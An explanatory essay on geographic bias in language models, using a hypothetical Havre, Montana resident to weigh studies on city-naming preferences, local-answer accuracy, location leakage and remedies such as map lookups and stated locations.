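If models' tendency to name well-known cities carried over from sentence completions to advice, people who live elsewhere could get answers about distant places. In a hypothetical case, a resident of Havre, Montana, might ask a chat model for a nearby hospital and be referred to one in Billings, about 320 km away, even though Havre has a hospital. The same resident might then ask about the local job market and get an answer about Seattle.

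The argument that such a habit harms people has four premises:

1. Completions favour some places more than a fair baseline predicts.
2. The same preference appears in the answers that people use.
3. People act on those answers.
4. People in seldom-named places lose by it.

All four conditions have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose 20% of the residents who need a hospital ask a chat model, 30% of the answers name a distant city, and 25% of the people who get such an answer follow it without checking. Only 1.5% of those residents would then make a needless trip, although even one such trip could be serious in an emergency. These rates are invented too, and nobody appears to have published real ones.

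The evidence that the first premise holds for "near" and US cities is suggestive. In the 93-city experiment, LLaMA leaned towards cities that web text often mentions alongside the prompt city, even after an adjustment for distance. But no one appears to have published naming shares for US cities alongside a baseline that includes distance and population. The strong defaults of chat models, and the restaurants that models never chose even from a fixed list, make the premise plausible but don't prove it for cities.

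Residents of a town that models leave out may get poor answers when they ask for help, and the town may miss out on visitors, customers and new residents because models never suggest it to outsiders. Most tests of model recommendations examine the suggestions that outsiders get.

### Where to move, travel or open a business

In *Unequal Opportunities* (2025), Dudy, Tholeti and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, to recommend US cities and towns for relocation, tourism and starting a business. The prompts appear in the *Supplementary material for Unequal Opportunities* (2025). Some were real requests from Reddit, including one from a family that wanted a Michigan town with cheap rent, fewer than 30,000 people and a lake or river within a short walk or bike ride. Others were generic, such as a request for cities or towns to visit in Wisconsin, and covered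 twelve states, four for each purpose.

The researchers measured how similar the recommendations were and compared the recommended places by income, rent, race, population and other characteristics. They found consistent demographic biases, with a skew towards affluent places, and warned of a "rich-get-richer" effect that could widen economic disparities.

This is good evidence for the second premise, because the prompts resemble what people ask. It can't show whether models favour some states over others, such as California over Montana, because each generic prompt already named a state. A richer town may also be a sensible place to open a bakery, so a difference in income isn't in itself an error. The wider disparities are a prediction, because Dudy and colleagues measured only recommendations, not the moves, trips or businesses that followed.

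One of their measures of concentration can also miss neglected towns. The Theil index, which economists use for income inequality, is

T = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ/μ) ln(fᵢ/μ),

where M is the number of different places that a model named, fᵢ is how often it named place i, and μ is the average of those counts. This works out as ln M − H, where H is the entropy. Suppose one model names the same five towns 100 times each, and another names 500 towns once each. Both score 0, which means perfect equality, because a town that a model never names doesn't enter the formula. The researchers also calculated the share of recommendations that the five most frequent places received. That share would be 100% for the model with five towns and 1% for the model with 500, so it is a much better guide to neglect.

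Language models can leave entire regions out of their travel advice. For *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), Qadri, Davani and colleagues told a model about an interest such as art, museums or spirituality and asked which city to visit. None of the 280 responses mentioned a city in Western, Central or Eastern Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean or three Pacific regions, which together make up eight of the study's 22 world regions. About 78 responses named a city in Northern Europe, always London, which has less than a tenth of that region's population. Paris accounted for 94% of the references to Western Europe and New York for 67% of those to North America.

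Chance probably doesn't explain the zeros. If a region had a 1% chance of appearing in each response, its chance of never appearing in 280 would be only 6%. However, the result depends on the interests in the prompts, and different interests might have produced some of the missing regions. London is also a good suggestion for someone who likes museums. The omission shows only across many responses, so no single traveller would notice it.

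Qadri and colleagues call this erasure by omission. They distinguish it from erasure by simplification, in which a model describes a place but reduces it to one theme. In a separate test with 50 cities, descriptions of African cities were less likely to mention culture, and more likely to mention the economy, than descriptions of European or American cities. Naming a place more often does not improve a shallow description of it, so simplification needs a separate remedy.

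### More than 12,000 questions about local life

For someone who lives in a place that models rarely name, accurate answers about it may matter more than how often a model suggests it to tourists. Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, tested accuracy with more than 12,000 questions about US places, drawn from census data, local news and social media.

On questions from local news, the models had a strong "urban advantage", and their answers about rural areas had less depth. On questions from social media, they did worse on dense urban areas, which the researchers attribute to the slang and complicated conversations of city forums. They call the problem in rural places a "poverty of data" and the one in well-documented cities a "poverty of precision".

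Rural residents get worse answers to only some kinds of question. Someone in Havre who asks about a change at the county hospital needs the kind of information found in local news, on which the models did worse for rural areas. Someone who asks which bar the locals like may be no worse off than a person in Chicago. The urban penalty may have a simpler cause than slang. Busy city forums discuss very obscure matters, so their questions could be harder.

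*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), an earlier test by the same research group, gives an idea of overall accuracy. It put 14,782 questions about 526 US counties to 13 models, counting versions with web search separately. One language model wrote the questions about news stories and Reddit threads, and another marked the answers. The marks agreed with human judgement in 96% of 200 cases.

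The best score was 56.8% on these questions and 15.5% on questions about figures from the census and similar sources, such as a county's median household income. The researchers applied a strict standard, accepting only answers within 2% of the true value. If the true income were $50,000, an answer of $52,000 would count as wrong.

A question about Havre's job market would probably involve figures like these, so a wrong answer is likely. But the scores were low for the whole country, and getting the unemployment rate wrong for nearly every place is a sign of general unreliability rather than geographic bias. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

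The test may understate the problem for the least documented places. Gao and colleagues chose the counties for the census questions from the 681 with complete data, out of more than 3,000 nationwide. They acknowledge that rural counties with little presence online remain under-represented.

### Do people follow the advice?

More than half of US adults said they used language models in 2025, according to Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026). That figure includes people who use them only to write emails or code. *Battle of Ontario* (Drescher, 2026) describes a young woman who asked ChatGPT for a well-reviewed nail salon nearby, an example closer to the Havre case. Her father concluded that people were moving away from Google searches.

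The wider evidence suggests a slower change. Near Media's *EP 282- Small Businesses Think Google Doesn't Matter. Their Customers Disagree* (2026), a trade podcast about a survey report on small businesses, says that customers still use Google for most local searches. Language models may still influence those searches, because Google now puts AI-written summaries above many results. But the finding suggests that people seldom rely on a chat model alone to find a local business.

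People who ask for advice also don't always follow it. A long-time resident of Havre knows about the local hospital and would notice the mistake at once, but someone who moved there last week might not. People usually have months to check advice about where to live or open a business, but only minutes in a medical emergency.

None of the studies described here tracked what users did. Researchers could test this directly by randomly giving residents of small towns one of two assistants, identical except that only one can look up distances. They could then compare which places the two groups chose and how far they travelled. For now, the third premise rests on general figures about use and on anecdotes.

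### What people might lose

The most serious losses would occur in emergencies. In *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used models, including Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, for uneven coverage of the world. They checked which of 4,916 cities with more than 100,000 people had names in each model's vocabulary, as a rough sign of how often its training text mentioned them. The vocabulary of BERT, an older model, included London and Paris but not Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. They also asked models which country a city is in.

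Another of their measures compares real distances with distances between the models' internal representations of cities:

GDI = (1 + D_sem) / (1 + D_geo).

GDI stands for geographical distortion index. D_sem is small when a model represents two cities similarly, and D_geo is the real distance between them, scaled from 0 to 1. Dividing by the real distance stops a remote country like Australia from looking neglected only because it is remote. Suppose two countries both have an average D_sem of 0.3 from the rest of the world, but D_geo is 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Their indices are 0.72 and 1.08, so the second country is more isolated in the model relative to its actual position.

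Decoupes and colleagues found that the models over-represented Western countries and under-represented parts of Africa, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. They also report that the regions most vulnerable to natural disasters often have poorer coverage. If an aid organisation used such a model to find place names in messages from a flooded area, it could miss the villages that most need help.

The study measured the overlap between weak coverage and disaster risk, but delayed or missing aid is an inference, since an organisation might use better software or have staff who know the area. The study also used models that are now old and compared only countries and continents, so it has little bearing on Montana.

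Damage to a place's reputation is another possible loss. Researchers at Oxford and the University of Kentucky compared how ChatGPT ranks places on topics such as food quality and governance. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2026), the geographer Mark Graham warned that repeated negative associations can "start to shape perceptions" of towns, cities and countries. This concern is reasonable, but the rankings don't measure what ChatGPT's readers came to believe. The US part of the comparison covered only 91 cities with more than 250,000 people. Montana has no city that large, so the comparison included no places in the state.

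The financial evidence has the same gap, because Chen and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect on restaurants' income. Across all this work, researchers have measured omissions, errors and negative descriptions in the models' answers, but have inferred the resulting losses of time, income, safety and reputation. The fourth premise is therefore the least tested of the four, although a wrong answer about a hospital would plainly be bad for anyone who followed it.

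### When a famous city is the better answer

A defender of the models could reply, in line with Talmy's account, that readers often need a famous reference point. Someone in Boston learns more about where Havre is from "about 170 km northeast of Great Falls" than from "near Chinook", a small town about 35 km to the east.

The reply holds for sentences that tell a stranger where Havre is, but it fails when a local asks "Which hospital is near Havre?" The local already knows where Havre is and needs a hospital that is close, whether or not it is famous.

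Visitors may need an answer that names somewhere close as much as residents do, as when a family is driving through Havre with a sick child. The best answer depends on whether the person wants to picture where a place is or to get somewhere, which is often clear from the question.

Naming a famous city can also mislead readers who don't know the area if the sentence leaves out the distance. A job applicant who reads that Havre is near Billings might expect a half-hour commute. Adding "320 km away" removes most of the risk and keeps the familiar name.

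### Adding the state or coordinates

The simplest remedy is a more exact prompt. Adding the state largely removed the second hotspot for Albany, so it is worth doing for any name that several places share. Coordinates are more precise and also work for a farm or road junction with no well-known name.

Both remedies help a model identify the place in the question, but they don't change which answer it tends to give once it has the right place. The requests in the restaurant study included coordinates and a search radius, yet the models still left out most restaurants. Similarly, a resident who writes "Havre, Montana" has ruled out other places called Havre, but a model that tends to answer "Billings" can still do so.

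### Looking places up

A map service can address the preference itself. To answer the hospital question, software would convert "Havre, Montana" to coordinates and search a database for hospitals within a chosen radius. It would then sort them by travel time, and the language model would only write the reply. A hospital in Billings couldn't rank above one in Havre, however often the model's training text mentions Billings.

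Assistants now offer parts of this. OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT Maps, a map search for shops, restaurants and other places, to users in Europe in August 2026 (Chris, 2026, *ChatGPT Maps*). By late September it showed reviews, photos and opening hours but had no navigation, according to *ChatGPT Maps 免登入怎麼用？* (免費資源網, 2026), a Taiwanese guide to the service. The mapping company Mapbox also has a plugin that adds place search, routes and travel times to ChatGPT. These descriptions of features don't show how often an assistant consults a map when someone asks an ordinary question.

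A lookup can still fail if the database lacks the place. Since 10 November 2026, eligible businesses have been able to claim their profiles in ChatGPT, according to Bizcommunity's *ChatGPT's new Business Hub raises the bar for location intelligence*, an article by a company that sells location services. This could help a small-town business correct wrong details, but it could also favour owners with the time and knowledge to claim a profile. No one appears to have measured its effect on which places ChatGPT names.

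The model may also have to choose from a long list of results, and its bias can again affect which places it names. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes an audit of restaurants and cafés in two areas of Bali. It ran 96 requests through ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, in 2,208 runs overall. The answers contained 9,791 recommendations but named only 689 of the 4,776 venues, leaving out 85.6%.

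The assistants left out 85.6% of the venues, whereas 9,791 random recommendations would have left out only about 13%. Some concentration is reasonable because the invented users had particular needs, and a late-night group has no use for a breakfast café. But the gap is large, and the result resembles what happened when Chen and colleagues gave models a fixed list. A lookup is therefore a strong remedy when one rule, such as the shortest travel time, determines the answer, but a much weaker one when the model has to judge which place is best.

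Ordinary web search is less dependable than a map, because it returns pages that the model must interpret. In LocalBench, search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on news and Reddit questions from 52.5% to 56.8% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 47.0% to 35.6%. GPT-4.1 declined to answer 7.1% of these questions when it had search, which explains at most 7.1 of the 11.4 points it lost. On numerical questions, search raised GPT-4.1's score from 6.2% to 15.5% and left Gemini's at 12.8%.

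The paper's summary gives a larger gain for Gemini, 13.6 points. That figure matches the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it, so it probably reflects both search and a better model.

Search also can't find local information that nobody has written down. *Collective Narrative Grounding* (2026) proposes that communities contribute their own local information to AI systems, partly because rural places are under-represented in the sources that models learn from. This addresses the shortage directly, but a town with few residents also has few possible contributors, so the information may be hardest to collect in the places that most need it.

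### Asking for several answers

Asking for ten places gives a model room to go beyond its default, but it is less clear how much repeating the request helps. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) gave four models 100 requests for lists, such as "Name 10 U.S. national parks", and repeated each one 100 times. Each request therefore produced about 1,000 names, few of them distinct. The table gives the median number of distinct items, with and without a random word at the start of the prompt.

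| Model | Ordinary prompt | With a random word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 18 | 35 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 31 | 33 |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average entropy corresponds to an effective number of about 12.6 items. Giving exactly the same list every time would produce 10, so asking Claude again adds very little variety. Adding a random word nearly doubled the variety for Gemma but hardly changed it for Claude or Nova. For Gemma, a meaningless string of letters worked as well as a real word. These are older models, and Agrawal and Goyal describe the improvements as relatively small.

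One long list is therefore more useful than many repeated requests. There are few hospitals around Havre, so a list of ten would probably include the local one if the model has any information about it. The list may also include hospitals that don't exist, as happened with restaurants, and it doesn't show which entry is closest, so the user should still check it against a map.

### Telling the model where the user is

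Many services automatically add the user's location to a request. A resident of Havre can then ask for "a hospital nearby" without naming the town. But the location can also affect answers to questions unrelated to places.

Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, call this location leakage. They ran 100 open-ended requests that didn't call for a location, each for users in 193 countries. They put the country in a short user profile before the request, in the developer's instructions to the model, or in both. When they asked Qwen3-8B for a metaphor about time and gave the location as Kiribati, it compared time to a tide in Kiribati. The table gives the share of answers that referred to the user's country or a place in it.

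| Model | In both | In the profile | In the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 31.7% | 22.3% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.4% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.3% | 9.3% | 12.2% |

Without a location, no model made such a reference in more than 0.04% of its answers. The researchers describe Llama's highest rate as 793 times its baseline, but that baseline was only eight answers in 19,300, so the percentages are more informative than the multiple.

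Instructing the model to "avoid being generic" may have contributed, since local detail is an easy way to follow that instruction. It can't be the whole explanation, because the profile didn't contain this phrase and still produced references in 9% to 22% of answers.

Mentioning a tide in Kiribati does little harm, and some users may enjoy the local detail. The effect would matter more if career advice or short stories kept returning to the user's home region. In all five models, average leakage was highest for countries in Oceania, so a bias towards the most prominent countries does not fully explain it. Col and Chan tested only countries, so the rate for a town like Havre is unknown.

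They also didn't test questions that need a location, so their results measure this remedy's drawbacks but not its benefits. BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues come closer to measuring the benefits in *Using LLMs for News*. In February 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for the day's news while making their connection appear to come from each of 18 countries. The 972 answers were only partly local, and the United States featured prominently whatever the apparent location.

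Their score for local focus can mislead because it is based on the average distance between the user and the places in the answer. Answers for France scored 0.25 and those for Argentina 0.63, on a scale where 0 is fully local. But if both countries received the same report about Washington, London and Beijing, the average distance would be about 4,900 km from Paris and 12,900 km from Buenos Aires, so Argentina's identical answer would look less local. The prominence of the United States is better evidence that a location alone doesn't guarantee local answers.

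Stating a home town may also do harm. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Never tell an AI you’re from Naples*, reports that four models with downloadable weights showed prejudice linked to the city a person comes from. A location that helps someone find a hospital could therefore put them at a disadvantage when a model screens their job application.

The safest design is probably to supply the location only when a question needs it. Retraining is not yet an alternative. When Col and Chan trained two small models on neutral answers, leakage hardly changed in Llama and increased in Qwen. Developers should also omit the location field when they have no location to supply. When the field contained "Unknown" instead of a country, Llama treated the word as a place name in up to 2.9% of its answers, in phrases such as "the kingdom of Unknown".
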